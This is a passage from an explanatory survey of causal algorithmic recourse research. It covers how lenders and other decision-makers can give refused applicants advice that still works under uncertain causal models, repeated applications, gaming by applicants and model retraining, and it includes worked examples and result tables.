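| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two features available, iCARMA gives nearly everyone advice that would flip the decision, but for about half of them it leads to a combination of features less common than their current one. The search finds advice for fewer people as their options narrow, partly because of its strict plausibility rule. Without that rule it found advice for more people, though the numbers still fell. With three or four features available, the search took more than two hours for the whole group, while a trained iCARMA took about ten minutes.

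Soft constraints did less damage. When iCARMA used people's rankings as weights that rose evenly with difficulty, the share of people told to change their least preferred feature fell from 85% to 3%, but the share of plausible outcomes also fell, from 89% to 53%. The exhaustive search kept every outcome plausible but still told 44% of people to change their least preferred feature. That advice is useless to someone who ranked a feature last because she cannot change it, so a recourse system would look better than it is if it relied on a form that collected only rankings.

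Personal limits can also hide unfairness. In one simulation, race had no effect on any feature or decision, but the researchers gave 90% of white applicants and only 5% of the others a profile that made them more likely to be able to change their income and savings. The cost and plausibility of the advice then differed between the groups. Some gap was expected from this assignment, but an audit that assumed everyone could change everything would have missed it. The preferences in all these experiments were random draws. Researchers would have to ask real applicants to learn how their limits are distributed and how often those limits leave them with no workable action.

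## Estimating the effect of an action when the causal equations are unknown

A real lender does not have the true equations that the searches in these simulations used. Its staff may be able to draw the causal graph, since most people know that income affects savings, but they cannot say exactly how much a particular applicant would save out of a raise. Researchers studying this problem usually estimate the equations from data, assuming that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden confounders, so the noise terms are independent.

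Data can rule out some equations. With enough records, a lender could tell whether people's savings differ by a personal amount or by a personal savings rate, because with a personal rate, savings vary more among high earners than among low earners. But some pairs of models fit every possible dataset equally well and still predict different effects of an action for the same person.

### Two models that no data can separate

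Plečko and colleagues construct such a pair. X can stand for whether a person has completed a course (1) or not (0), and W for her test score. X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the noise term U_W is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the bank approves anyone with W ≥ 1.

Model A: W := X + U_W

Model B: W := X + U_W if X = 0, and W := X − U_W if X = 1

A bell curve centred on zero looks the same when flipped, so in both models people without the course score 0 on average, people with it score 1, and the spread is the same. A randomised trial of the course would produce these same figures under either model.

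A person with X = 0 and W = 0.5 must have U_W = 0.5. If she takes the course, her score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 in Model A, so the bank approves her, but 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in Model B, so the bank refuses her again. The models disagree about almost every refused person who hasn't taken the course. Taking it would get 41% of them approved in Model A (those who scored between 0 and 1) and 59% in Model B (those who scored 0 or less).

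Model B may look contrived, because its course turns the strongest students into the weakest. A milder version would be a remedial course that helps weak students and holds strong ones back, which is easy to imagine. Model A might still be more plausible on common-sense grounds, but the data give no reason to prefer it, because the scores from Model B also fit "course effect plus independent noise" perfectly.

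Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) use a similar pair of models in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* to prove that, in general, nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, whatever the amount and type of data, unless the action affects no other feature. Even the true equations do not always suffice. In one of their models, some people's features are compatible with several values of a noise term, so the correct model gives only a range of outcomes.

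### A population-level query can go wrong too

If data cannot settle what would happen to one person, a lender might ask what happens to people like her. The answer depends heavily on what "like her" means, as another example from Plečko and colleagues shows. Four features take the values 0 or 1, and each noise term is a fair coin flip:

V₁ := U₁
V₂ := U₂
V₃ := V₁ and U₃
V₄ := V₂ or U₄

The bank approves anyone whose four features add up to at least 2.5, so a person needs at least three of them to equal 1. An applicant has 0 on all four, and the proposed action sets V₁ and V₄ to 1.

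Suppose the bank considers people who have had V₁ and V₄ set to 1 and who match the applicant on the other two features, V₂ = 0 and V₃ = 0. Their total is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the bank approves none of them. The applicant's own chance of approval after the same changes is 1/2. Her V₃ was 0 because her V₁ was 0, so it gives no information about her U₃. Once V₁ is 1, V₃ equals U₃, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

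The population-level query failed because it matched on V₃, which the action can change, and so picked out exactly the people for whom the action did not change it. Matching only on V₂, which the action can't affect, also gives 1/2. The example therefore rules out only population-level queries that match on variables the action can change, and doesn't show that recourse needs counterfactual reasoning, as Plečko and colleagues take it to. The course example is better evidence against queries that match only on variables the action can't affect. In both of its models, half of all people who take the course score at least 1, but the person who scored 0.5 is certain to succeed in one model and certain to fail in the other.

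### Averaging over the equations that fit

Karimi and colleagues propose two methods, one for the individual question and one for the population-level question. The individual method assumes that noise is additive and follows a bell curve, which excludes Model B by assumption. It doesn't commit to a single equation for each feature r, and instead uses a Gaussian process:

X_r := f_r(pa_r) + U_r, with f_r ~ GP(0, k_r) and U_r ~ N(0, σ_r²)

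Here pa_r stands for the direct causes of feature r. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k_r sets how closely the function's values should agree at two similar inputs, which makes smooth curves more probable than jagged ones. Fitting the Gaussian process to the lender's records concentrates the distribution on curves that pass near the data, but it stays wide where there are few records.

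The method then follows the usual three steps of abduction, action and prediction, but with a distribution at each step where there used to be a number. Let x be the list of observed values of feature r for n people, K the n × n table of kernel values between their causes, and I the identity matrix. Given the data, the n noise terms have

mean σ²(K + σ²I)⁻¹x and covariance σ²(I − σ²(K + σ²I)⁻¹)

Let μ and s be the applicant's own mean and variance from these formulas. If an action gives her new causes, her new value of the feature follows a bell curve with

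mean μ + k̃ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹x and variance s + k̃₀ − k̃ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k̃

where k̃ lists the kernel values between her new causes and everyone's recorded causes, and k̃₀ is the kernel value of her new causes with themselves. The mean is her estimated noise plus the height of the fitted curve at her new causes. The variance adds the uncertainty about her noise to the uncertainty about the curve. When the effects run through several features, the method draws random values for each in causal order.

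The applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 20 (in thousands of dollars). Suppose the fitted curve gives typical savings of 25 at an income of 50 (standard deviation 1) and 35 at an income of 70 (standard deviation 3). Her noise term is then about 20 − 25 = −5. If she raises her income to 70, her predicted savings are 35 − 5 = 30, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2.

Adding the variances treats the two errors as independent, although both come from the same fitted curve. If she changed nothing, her savings would stay at exactly 20, yet the formula would still give some uncertainty. It therefore overstates the uncertainty for small changes.

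### A safety margin

A lender that approves anyone with income + 2 × savings ≥ 130 would now predict a score of 130 for her, with a standard deviation of 6.3. The raise to 70 has an even chance of working. Karimi and colleagues replace the requirement that the action must succeed with a probabilistic constraint:

minimise cost(a) subject to E[h(x′)] ≥ 0.5 + γ·√Var[h(x′)]

Here h is the lender's model, which gives a score from 0 to 1 and approves at 0.5 or above. The features after the action, x′, are uncertain. The number γ sets the safety margin. With γ = 0, the expected score only has to reach 0.5. If γ is larger, the expected score must exceed 0.5 by a wider margin when the outcome is less certain.

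If the lender's model outputs only 0 or 1, the constraint depends only on the chance of approval p, because the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Solving for p shows that γ = 2 requires a chance of about 95%. If the uncertainty stayed the same, the applicant would then need an income of about $75,000, rather than the $70,000 that would be enough if the equation were known.

### Asking about similar people

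The population-level method drops the assumption about additive noise. It rests on the CATE, the average effect of an action among people with given features, and it uses the careful version of "people like her". The group shares her values on every feature that the action cannot affect, and the method predicts the rest afresh:

E[h(x_nd, θ, X_d) | do(X_A = θ), x_nd] ≥ 0.5 + γ·√Var[h]

In this formula A is the set of features she acts on, θ their new values, X_d the features downstream of them, and x_nd her values on the features that are not downstream. If there are no hidden confounders, the lender's records determine the distribution of the downstream features:

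p(X_d | do(X_A = θ), x_nd) = ∏ p(X_r | pa_r), multiplied over the features r in d

This differs from looking up people who already have the new values, because their high savings are a sign of high income and not a cause of it.

The method makes weaker assumptions, but in exchange it ignores information in the applicant's own downstream features. Her savings of 20 are $5,000 less than is typical for her income, but savings are downstream of income, so the method discards that information when she acts on income. The average person with an income of 65 has savings of 32.5 and a score of exactly 130. Without a safety margin, the method would therefore recommend an income of 65, but she would save only 27.5 and score 120.

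If savings at a given income have a standard deviation of 5, a margin with γ = 2 raises the advised income to about 73. That income works for about 95% of the group, including her. Someone who saves $5,000 more than is typical gets the same advice but needs an income of only 60.

To estimate each p(X_r | pa_r), Karimi and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The decoder turns a feature's causes and some random numbers into a plausible value of the feature. The encoder, which is needed for training, works backwards from a recorded value to the random numbers that could have produced it. The paper also tests a variant that applies the encoder to the applicant's own record. This resembles abduction, but the paper calls the output a "pseudo-counterfactual" because the random numbers are not guaranteed to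 correspond to her real noise terms.

Karimi and colleagues suggest choosing between the individual and population-level questions based on what the noise terms represent. The individual question is right if they are mostly lasting traits of the person, while the population-level question fits better if they are circumstances that may differ by the time she applies again. A lender can also mix the two, feature by feature. Plečko and colleagues handle cases in between with a copula, a function that links a person's standing before the action to her standing after it.

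To solve either problem, the method takes each permitted set of features in turn and looks for the best new values by gradient descent on

cost(a) + λ(threshold − E[h])

while it raises the weight λ for as long as the action falls short of the threshold. It estimates E[h] by averaging over random draws. For that to work, the method has to know how each draw would shift if θ changed slightly, so it writes every draw as a smooth function of θ and of random numbers that do not depend on θ. The lender's model must be smooth as well. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees and changes in jumps, Karimi and colleagues tried a grid of values instead.

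### Tests on simulated applicants

Karimi and colleagues compared these methods with advice based on a single best-fitting equation for each feature. They fitted these equations once by linear regression and once by kernel ridge regression, which can follow curves. The first set of tests used three features with the graph X₁ → X₂, X₁ → X₃, X₂ → X₃, and data generated from three different sets of equations. They counted advice as valid if it produced a favourable decision under the true equations, and measured cost as the size of the change relative to each feature's range. The margin was γ = 2. Each cell gives the share of valid advice, followed by the average cost, for 100 people.

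| Method | Linear equations | Curved equations, additive noise | Non-additive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%, 10.9 | 100%, 20.1 | 100%, 13.2 |
| Linear regression | 100%, 11.0 | 54%, 20.6 | 98%, 14.0 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 90%, 10.7 | 91%, 20.6 | 70%, 13.2 |
| Gaussian process | 100%, 12.2 | 100%, 21.9 | 95%, 13.4 |
| CATE with true distributions | 90%, 11.9 | 97%, 26.3 | 100%, 13.5 |
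| CATE with CVAE | 89%, 12.1 | 98%, 26.0 | 100%, 13.6 |

On the nonlinear equations, recommendations based on linear regression failed nearly half the time. In these equations, X₂ rises with X₁ along an S-shaped curve, so a straight line overestimates the gains after the curve levels off. On the linear equations, the CATE method's recommendations failed for about one person in ten, even when it had the true distributions. More data would not fix this, because the safety margin is too small to cover the least typical members of a group.

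Karimi and colleagues use the non-additive column to recommend the CATE method when noise is not additive, but linear regression, whose assumptions are just as wrong there, scored 98%. The choice of features explains most of this. Acting on X₃ alone, on X₂ and X₃, or on all three features leaves nothing downstream to predict, so such advice works under any equations. Linear regression gave advice of this kind to 96 of the 100 people, the CATE method with a CVAE to 95, the Gaussian process to 93, and kernel ridge regression to only 66. The ranking of the methods is therefore weak evidence of how well each predicts non-additive effects. When Karimi and colleagues repeated the test with a grid search, the CATE method's validity fell to 94%, compared with 88% for the Gaussian process and 92% for linear regression.

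The second test used a simulated loan population with seven features: gender, age, education, loan amount, loan duration, income and savings. Karimi and colleagues chose equations that seemed intuitive to them, loosely based on the German credit data. Applicants could change their education, loan amount, income and savings. Karimi and colleagues set the margin to γ = 2.5 and tried three kinds of model for the lender.

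| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%, 15.8 | 100%, 11.0 | 100%, 15.2 |
| Linear regression | 19%, 15.4 | 80%, 11.0 | 94%, 15.6 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 41%, 15.6 | 87%, 11.1 | 92%, 15.1 |
| Gaussian process | 100%, 18.0 | 100%, 11.7 | 100%, 16.3 |
| CATE with CVAE | 94%, 23.7 | 95%, 12.0 | 100%, 17.9 |

With a logistic regression as the lender's model, advice based on linear regression required about as much change as the best possible advice but worked for only 19% of people. The smallest action that a fitted model predicts will win approval stops right at the approval line, so a person falls short if the model overestimates the action's effect even slightly. A systematic overestimate leaves nearly everyone short. In this population, savings rise with income only above a certain income, so a straight line fitted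 to everyone would wrongly predict extra savings for people below it.

The random forest results support this interpretation. The forest's score changes in jumps, so advice tends to land well past the decision threshold. The Gaussian process's expected score minus its margin averaged 0.66 with the random forest, compared with 0.50 with logistic regression. Single-equation advice succeeded more than 90% of the time with the random forest.

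The Gaussian process gave correct advice to everyone, at a cost 14% above the minimum with logistic regression, while the CATE method's cost was 50% above the minimum. Nobody can act on gender or age, so the advice uses only the equations for loan duration, income and savings. All three have additive Gaussian noise, as the Gaussian process assumes, so the test shows only that the method works when this untestable assumption is true.

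Li and colleagues repeated the curved-equation test in 2026 with 128 training records and 1,000 refused people, who could each act on one feature. Among people who received advice, it worked for 64.8% with linear regression and 99.4% with Gaussian processes. The Gaussian-process search found no advice for about 11% of people, compared with fewer than 1% for linear regression. Only the Gaussian-process search used a safety margin, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the better curve and how much from the margin.

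### One model for the whole graph

Karimi and colleagues train a separate model for each feature, so an error in one can affect every feature downstream. To avoid this, Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera (2021), in *VACA*, trained a single neural network on all the features at once. It gives each feature a latent variable, a hidden quantity that stands in for the noise term, and passes information only along the arrows of the causal graph. To simulate an intervention, it removes the arrows into the feature being changed. The network needs enough layers to carry information along the whole graph. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, the part that generates the features needs at least one hidden layer, or a change in X₁ would never reach X₃. The researchers used VACA to check whether credit decisions were fair, and did not compute recourse with it.

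Nothing guarantees that VACA's latent variables match the real noise terms. *Causal normalizing flows* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, 2023) gives such a guarantee for a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts features into noise terms and can be reversed exactly. The guarantee requires smooth, invertible equations, no cycles and no hidden confounders, and it covers models in which each feature increases with its own noise term. If two such models produce the same data, their noise terms differ only in scale, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Changing the scale does not change a counterfactual, so within this family the data are enough to determine an individual's counterfactuals. In theory the flow needs only the causal order of the features, and it can treat features as a single block where nobody knows how they affect one another.

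This is consistent with the course example because Model B lies outside the family. In Model B, a higher noise term lowers the score among people who have taken the course. A flow trained on data from Model B would learn Model A and wrongly predict a score of 1.5 for the person who scored 0.5. The effect of the noise term cannot reverse like this in smooth invertible equations when the cause varies continuously, but it can when the cause is a yes-or-no feature such as having taken a course.

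CARMA, which replaces the separate search for each applicant with a trained network, gets its counterfactuals from a flow of this type. The flow's assumptions are much weaker than assuming additive Gaussian noise, and Majumdar and Valera describe them as minor. But the advice to each applicant still depends on them, and no lender can test from its records whether each feature increases with its noise.

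### Errors in the graph

All these methods assume the causal graph is known. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which studies how people's responses to advice change the data a lender's model receives, assumes the full structural causal model is known and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

Li and colleagues look for advice that works under several candidate graphs, and they fit Gaussian processes separately for each graph. Their candidates usually form a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independences in the data. Records alone can't show which graph in the class is correct, however many records are collected.

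Li and colleagues prove that sometimes no action succeeds under every causal graph consistent with the data, even if one succeeds under the true graph. For example, suppose an applicant can change only her savings, the lender looks only at her debt, and the data do not show which of the two affects the other. Saving more may get her the loan if savings reduce debt, but it will not change her debt if debt instead prevents saving.

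Adding candidate graphs leaves fewer people with advice. In a loan simulation of 1,000 people who could not act directly on their savings, the share who received advice fell from 20% to 1.9% when the original four graphs were joined by four in which savings affect income. Requiring advice to succeed under only half of the eight graphs raised the share to 20.2%, and more people also succeeded under the true equations. On the chain of 20 features, however, relaxing the rule had led to fewer successes.

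Checking many graphs by random sampling also lets some actions pass by luck, and the search can select one of these because it keeps whichever passing action takes the least effort. On the 20-feature chain, the strict search returned advice for 341 people, but only 229 of those actions still passed under all the fitted models when Li and colleagues drew new samples. With three features, about 97% passed again.

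The Gaussian processes, the CATE method, VACA, the flows and the multi-graph search also assume that there are no hidden confounders. Without that assumption, data and a graph may not determine even the average effect of an action. Von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) instead compute bounds on that effect in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*.

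## What happens after a person follows the advice

The methods so far compute what an action would do if a person took it at once and nothing else changed. But a refused applicant may need months to earn more or finish a course. By the time she reapplies, her circumstances may have changed and the lender may have retrained its model. Even if the lender then approves her, she may be no more likely to repay than before, in which case the advice has cost the lender money.

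### A second attempt under new circumstances

A structural counterfactual holds a person's noise terms fixed. Plečko and colleagues argue that this is the wrong quantity for advice, because a refusal and a second application happen at different times. Their example is a repeated exam. Let X be 1 if a student attends office hours and 0 if not, and let the test score be

T := X + 2·U₁ − U₂ + U₃

where U₁ is ability, U₂ is stress and U₃ is sleep. The three are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A student passes with a score of at least 1.

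A student skipped office hours and scored 0. If all three noise terms stay the same, office hours raise her score to exactly 1, so she is certain to pass. But after two weeks, only her ability is likely to be the same. Suppose stress and sleep take new values from the same distributions. The noise total 2·U₁ − U₂ + U₃ has variance 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and ability, which both attempts share, contributes 4 of the 6. If the first total was n, the second has mean (4/6)·n and variance 6 − 4²/6 = 10/3. For this student n is 0, so her new score averages 1 and her chance of passing is 1/2.

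Someone who knew her noise terms could predict better, because her score alone does not distinguish her from a student of average ability on an average day. Suppose her ability is 1 and she was stressed (U₂ = 1) and short of sleep (U₃ = −1). After office hours her score would average 1 + 2 = 3 with a variance of 2, which gives a chance of about 92%. (Plečko and colleagues print 0.76, which leaves out the doubling of ability in their own equation.)

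The same formulas give the chances of students with other first scores, all of whom skipped office hours the first time.

| First score | New score with office hours, same noise | Chance of passing with office hours, new stress and sleep | Chance of passing without office hours, new stress and sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 (pass) | 57% | 36% |
| 0 | 1 (pass) | 50% | 29% |
| −2 | −1 (fail) | 23% | 10% |

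Holding the noise fixed overestimates the chance of passing for students just below the pass mark and underestimates it for those far below it. The last column also matters when evaluating advice, because half of the students who scored 0 would pass after office hours, but 29% would have passed without them. Office hours therefore account for only 21 percentage points.

Plečko and colleagues represent this with a recourse SCM, an ordinary structural causal model plus a distribution P(u* | u) that gives the noise terms after the action, u*, in terms of those before it, u. Each noise term has a fixed part, such as ability, and a variable part, such as stress. The aim is still to find the cheapest action, but the constraint becomes

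P(approval after the action | her recorded features) ≥ t

where t is the required chance of success and the recourse SCM supplies the probability.

### What first applications can show about second ones

A lender does not observe noise terms and often has records only of first applications. Plečko and colleagues define a condition, post-recourse stability, under which those records are still informative. It requires that features the action cannot affect keep their noise terms. For features the action can affect, the fixed part of the noise must stay the same and the variable part must come from the same distribution as before.

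The stability condition fails if students are more anxious before a second exam. If their stress averages 1 and their sleep averages −1, the noise total falls by 2 on average. The student who scored 0 would then have a 14% chance of passing after office hours, and no one could detect this from the first round of results. Stability also fails in the other direction when people improve with practice, as they may on a standardised test.

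If stability holds, a feature's distribution given its causes is the same after the action as in the old records. So if a borrower raises her income to $70,000, the lender can estimate the distribution of her savings from people who already earn $70,000. The lender cannot tell from the records where in that distribution she would fall. Her current position offers a clue, which Plečko and colleagues measure by her rank, the share of people with the same values of the causes whose savings are no higher than hers.

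The method then uses Frank's copula to link her rank before the action to her rank after it. The copula's single parameter, expressed as Kendall's τ, is a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. At τ = 1 she keeps her exact rank, and at τ = 0 her new rank is independent of her old one. These two values correspond to the individual and population-level questions that Karimi and colleagues posed. As τ approaches −1, ranks reverse, as they do in the model where a course turns the strongest students into the weakest. Choosing between models that no data could distinguish therefore reduces to choosing τ.

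The applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 20, in thousands of dollars, and needs income + 2 × savings ≥ 130. Suppose that savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 around an average of 25 at her current income and 35 at an income of 70. She saves less than 84% of people with her income. If she earns 70, she needs savings of at least 30, which means keeping at least her current rank. At τ = 1 she just succeeds. Her chance of success is about 50% at τ = 0.9, 62% at τ = 0.5 and 84% at τ = 0. A weaker link helps her because she saves less than average for her income, but it would hurt someone who relied on saving more than others.

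The first of their three algorithms carries out this calculation for a whole causal graph:

1. Estimate from the old records how each feature is distributed for given values of its causes.
2. Find the person's rank on each feature that the action can affect.
3. Draw many possible new ranks from the copula.
4. Convert each new rank into a value of the feature, using the new values of its causes, and continue down the graph.

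The algorithm cannot estimate τ, so Plečko and colleagues run it with several values to see how much the results depend on it. They applied it to the HELOC dataset, which covers 10,459 applicants for a home equity line of credit (a loan secured on a house). They trained a random forest to predict credit risk, kept its ten most important features and assumed a causal graph over them. They then picked refused applicants whose share of accounts with no late payments was below 70% and whose revolving balances exceeded 50% of their credit limits. The proposed action raised the share of accounts with no late payments to 85% and cut balances to 20% of the limits. With 100 simulated outcomes per person, the predicted scores spread more widely as τ fell from 1 to 0.7.

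This example shows how the calculation behaves, but it does not test the predictions, since the dataset has no second applications. The action is also questionable. An applicant can pay down her balances, but she cannot simply set the share of accounts on which she has never been late to 85%, because that share depends on her past payments.

### Learning from people who have acted

A lender can record a person's data before and after they act on its advice. Plečko and colleagues call these paired records recourse data. Their second algorithm estimates τ from the pairs by finding the value that makes the observed new ranks most probable given the old ones. It conditions on the old ranks because only refused people have a reason to act, so the old ranks in the data are not a fair sample of everyone's.

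The algorithm then tests whether Frank's copula fits the data. It measures the gap between the observed pairs of ranks and those the fitted copula predicts, and compares this gap with the gaps in many datasets simulated from the copula. It re-estimates the ranks in each simulation so that ordinary estimation error does not count as evidence against the copula.

To check the test, they fitted equations to six HELOC features and simulated second applications. In one version, old and new ranks followed Frank's copula with τ = 2/3. In the other, each person's new rank was a random value between her old rank and the top, so nobody's rank fell and stability failed. They repeated the test 100 times with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs. The p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 in the first version, as they should when the copula is correct, and clustered near 0 in the second. A rejection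 could mean that the ranks follow a different copula, that stability failed, or that the causal graph lacks a hidden confounder, and the test does not show which.

The third algorithm uses neither the copula nor stability. It predicts a feature's new value directly from its old value, its old causes and its new causes, which requires many pairs. Plečko and colleagues prove that, for linear models, using the old values improves prediction when there is enough data. If the noise before and after the action has correlation ρ, the variance of the prediction error falls from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ². In the exam example ρ is 2/3, so the variance falls from 6 to 10/3, as in the earlier calculation. With small samples, the extra step can make predictions worse because its estimation error shrinks more slowly.

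In the version of the simulation where nobody fell behind, three methods predicted outcomes for 50 people. The third algorithm came closest to the true distribution of outcomes. A regression on the new causes alone came second, and the copula method came last because its assumptions were false. So a lender that wrongly assumes stability can make worse predictions than one that ignores a person's history.

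The algorithms can handle cases where only some refused people follow the advice, provided that who follows it depends only on recorded features. Plečko and colleagues leave other cases to future work. This is a serious gap for lending, because the most determined applicants are probably the most likely both to follow advice and to succeed.

### Being accepted and being qualified

A successful second application may still be a bad outcome for the lender. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a favourable prediction, from improvement, a favourable change in the actual outcome the model is meant to predict, and an applicant who gains acceptance without improvement has gamed the model.

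In one example, a hospital turns away visitors who probably have Covid. The model assumes that half of the visitors are vaccinated, and that 91% of vaccinated people and 9% of unvaccinated people are free of Covid. It also assumes that 95% of people without Covid have no symptoms and 95% of infected people have symptoms. A logistic regression trained on 2,000 visitors admits everyone without symptoms and refuses everyone else. If suppressing symptoms has a cost of 0.1 and getting vaccinated has a cost of 0.5, the causal methods described so far recommend suppressing symptoms, for example with cough drops. Refused visitors who follow this advice are all admitted, but they are no less infectious.

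A correct causal graph of the features does not prevent this, because the graph leaves out the outcome itself. ICR adds the outcome Y as a variable, with Y = 1 as the favourable state, and changes the constraint:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Here a is the action, x is the person's current features and γ is the required chance of improvement. Changing a feature can change Y only if the feature is a cause of Y, so the search considers only causes of Y. In the hospital example, it considers only vaccination.

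The individual version of ICR needs every equation, including the one for Y. Abduction is harder than usual because nobody knows whether the refused visitor is infected, so the method runs the calculation for both possibilities and weights the results by their probabilities. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms almost certainly has Covid, so she is almost certainly not one of the 9% for whom, in the model, vaccination would backfire. Her chance of being free of Covid after vaccination is 99.5%. The group version needs only the causal graph and ordinary records, and it uses the same comparison group as the population-level method of Karimi and colleagues. Vaccination can affect every other recorded feature here, so the group is everybody and the chance of being free of Covid after vaccination is 91%.

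ICR doesn't require acceptance, but it can still guarantee a minimum chance of it. Suppose that the decision model's average score after the action equals γ and that it accepts anyone who scores above t. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so if a share η is accepted,

γ ≤ η·1 + (1 − η)·t, and therefore η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%. König and colleagues prove that, for the group version, the best possible model trained on ordinary records meets the condition on the average score if there are no hidden confounders and the new features occur in those records. For the individual version, they propose a new model that also uses the person's old features and the action she took, since the new features alone may not show that she has improved. Using this model could be hard to defend in practice, because two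 applicants with identical current files could get different decisions if the lender had once refused one of them.

The experiments used four simulated datasets with known equations, with 10 runs of 200 people each. Each cell below gives the share of people who improved, the share accepted by a model refitted to the same kind of data, and the average cost. The table uses the individual versions of causal recourse, which targets a 95% chance of acceptance, and ICR, which targets a 95% chance of improvement.

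| Dataset | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes of the outcome | 41%, 60%, 3.1 | 49%, 67%, 2.4 | 95%, 99%, 4.1 |
| Three features, one an effect of the outcome | 17%, 67%, 2.3 | 23%, 73%, 2.2 | 96%, 98%, 3.3 |
| Programming skill | 0%, 76%, 1.3 | 0%, 66%, 0.1 | 98%, 98%, 11.2 |
| Covid screening | 0%, 100%, 0.6 | 0%, 99%, 0.5 | 95%, 95%, 2.0 |

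In the programming test, an employer predicts skill from experience, education and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The older methods recommended only changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, such as adding contributions. ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience, at about a hundred times the cost of causal recourse. But when König and colleagues lowered the target to 75% on the second dataset, ICR's average cost was 2.2, slightly less than causal recourse's, and 77% of people improved, compared with 25%.

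The first row shows a weakness of the older methods even when gaming is impossible. The original model accepts people once their score reaches 0.5, so the easiest successful action leaves a person with about an even chance of a good outcome. A lender that needs more than half of its new borrowers to repay would have to set a higher threshold.

König and colleagues conclude that a refitted model is unlikely to accept people who followed the older methods' advice. Their results are less severe, with acceptance after a refit ranging from 60% to 86% in three of the tests and from 91% to 100% in the Covid test. Every test gave ICR the correct equations, so the results show what it can do with perfect causal knowledge.

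ICR does not recommend easier changes that could get an applicant the loan without making her more likely to repay, and she might object because she wants the loan. König and colleagues reply that such changes are an unreliable way to get it. A lender that promises to honour advice to make them commits itself to wrong decisions, and without a promise the applicant may waste her effort. This weakens the case for treating a counterfactual explanation as a binding promise, since the promise would protect her at the lender's expense. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified when the model's task is itself morally questionable.

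Another response is to change the model so that people gain nothing by gaming it, for example by giving symptoms less weight. That would make the hospital's predictions worse, because symptoms are a good sign of infection among people who have not suppressed them.

ICR is also unsuitable for people who want to contest a decision, so König and colleagues suggest giving them ordinary counterfactual explanations as well.

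### Advice that survives retraining

Gaming also changes the data the next model learns from. In the hospital example, König and colleagues retrained the model on 2,000 original records and 2,000 records of visitors after the advice. The new model refuses all unvaccinated visitors, with or without symptoms. About 87% of the refused visitors were not already vaccinated, so the cough drops would no longer work for them.

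Predictions are performative when they change the data they are about. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study when advice remains valid after people act on it and the data change. They call a method performatively valid if the best model retrained on old records and records of people who followed the advice, mixed in any proportions, still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted.

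Advice is provably safe if, once a person's new features are known, knowing what action she took gives no further information about her outcome. Without hidden confounders, this condition can fail only if the action changes an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom, or if the action depends on such an effect, even when it changes only causes of the outcome.

For the first, they describe a psychiatric hospital that decides each day whether a patient may go out. Let X_C be a long-term score, Y how safe the patient is that day and X_E the result of a quick examination:

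Y := X_C + U_Y
X_E := Y + U_E

The noise terms and the long-term score X_C follow standard normal distributions, and the hospital wants to discharge patients with Y ≥ 0. The best model averages the two scores, so it accepts a patient if X_C + X_E ≥ 0. A patient with X_C = −1 and X_E = 0 could be discharged by giving better answers that raise X_E to 1. But if her mood that day is a fresh draw, her chance of being safe is only 16%. People who follow this advice land exactly on the old decision boundary, so retraining on even a few of their records lowers the estimated chance of being safe below one half for everyone on the boundary with a negative long-term score. The retrained model then rejects them.

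A second, subtler problem can arise in hiring. Suppose half of the applicants have a degree. Let U be an applicant's drive to learn independently, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Applicants without a degree are qualified if U > 0.55, and those with a degree if U > 0.45. Among applicants without a degree, only the qualified ones are active on GitHub, while everyone with a degree is active. The employer therefore refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and might advise them to get a degree, which is a real cause of being qualified.

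However, everyone who gets this advice has U ≤ 0.55. Once they have a degree, only those with U between 0.45 and 0.55 are qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18% of them. Among people who had a degree from the start, 55% are qualified. If one in five degree holders got their degree by following the advice, the share of all degree holders who are qualified is 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 55% = 47.6%. This is below half, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never needed advice.

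If the employer set a target above 18%, the individual version of ICR would avoid this case because it uses the applicant's lack of GitHub activity. The group version would not, because its estimate for a degree is 55%.

König and colleagues identify two conditions under which advice that changes only causes is safe. In the first, the noise terms of the outcome and its effects take new, independent values after the action. New circumstances made the exam student's success less certain, but they help here because the advice then carries no information about the person's later state. In the second, the noise stays the same, and the equations make it possible to recover its combined effect from the features. Linear equations with additive noise meet this condition, as do many with multiplicative noise. Neither condition makes it safe to advise changing effects.

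The tests covered five kinds of equations on simulated data and a model of first-year college grades fitted to real records. Each setting had one cause and one effect. The model was then retrained on data in which a third of the records came from people who had acted on the advice. The acceptance rate fell sharply for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, by nearly 80 percentage points in the grades test. For people who had followed ICR, it stayed the same in every setting, including three whose equations met neither condition. In one of these, the individual version of ICR raised the chance of a good outcome among people with the same features by up to 60 percentage points.

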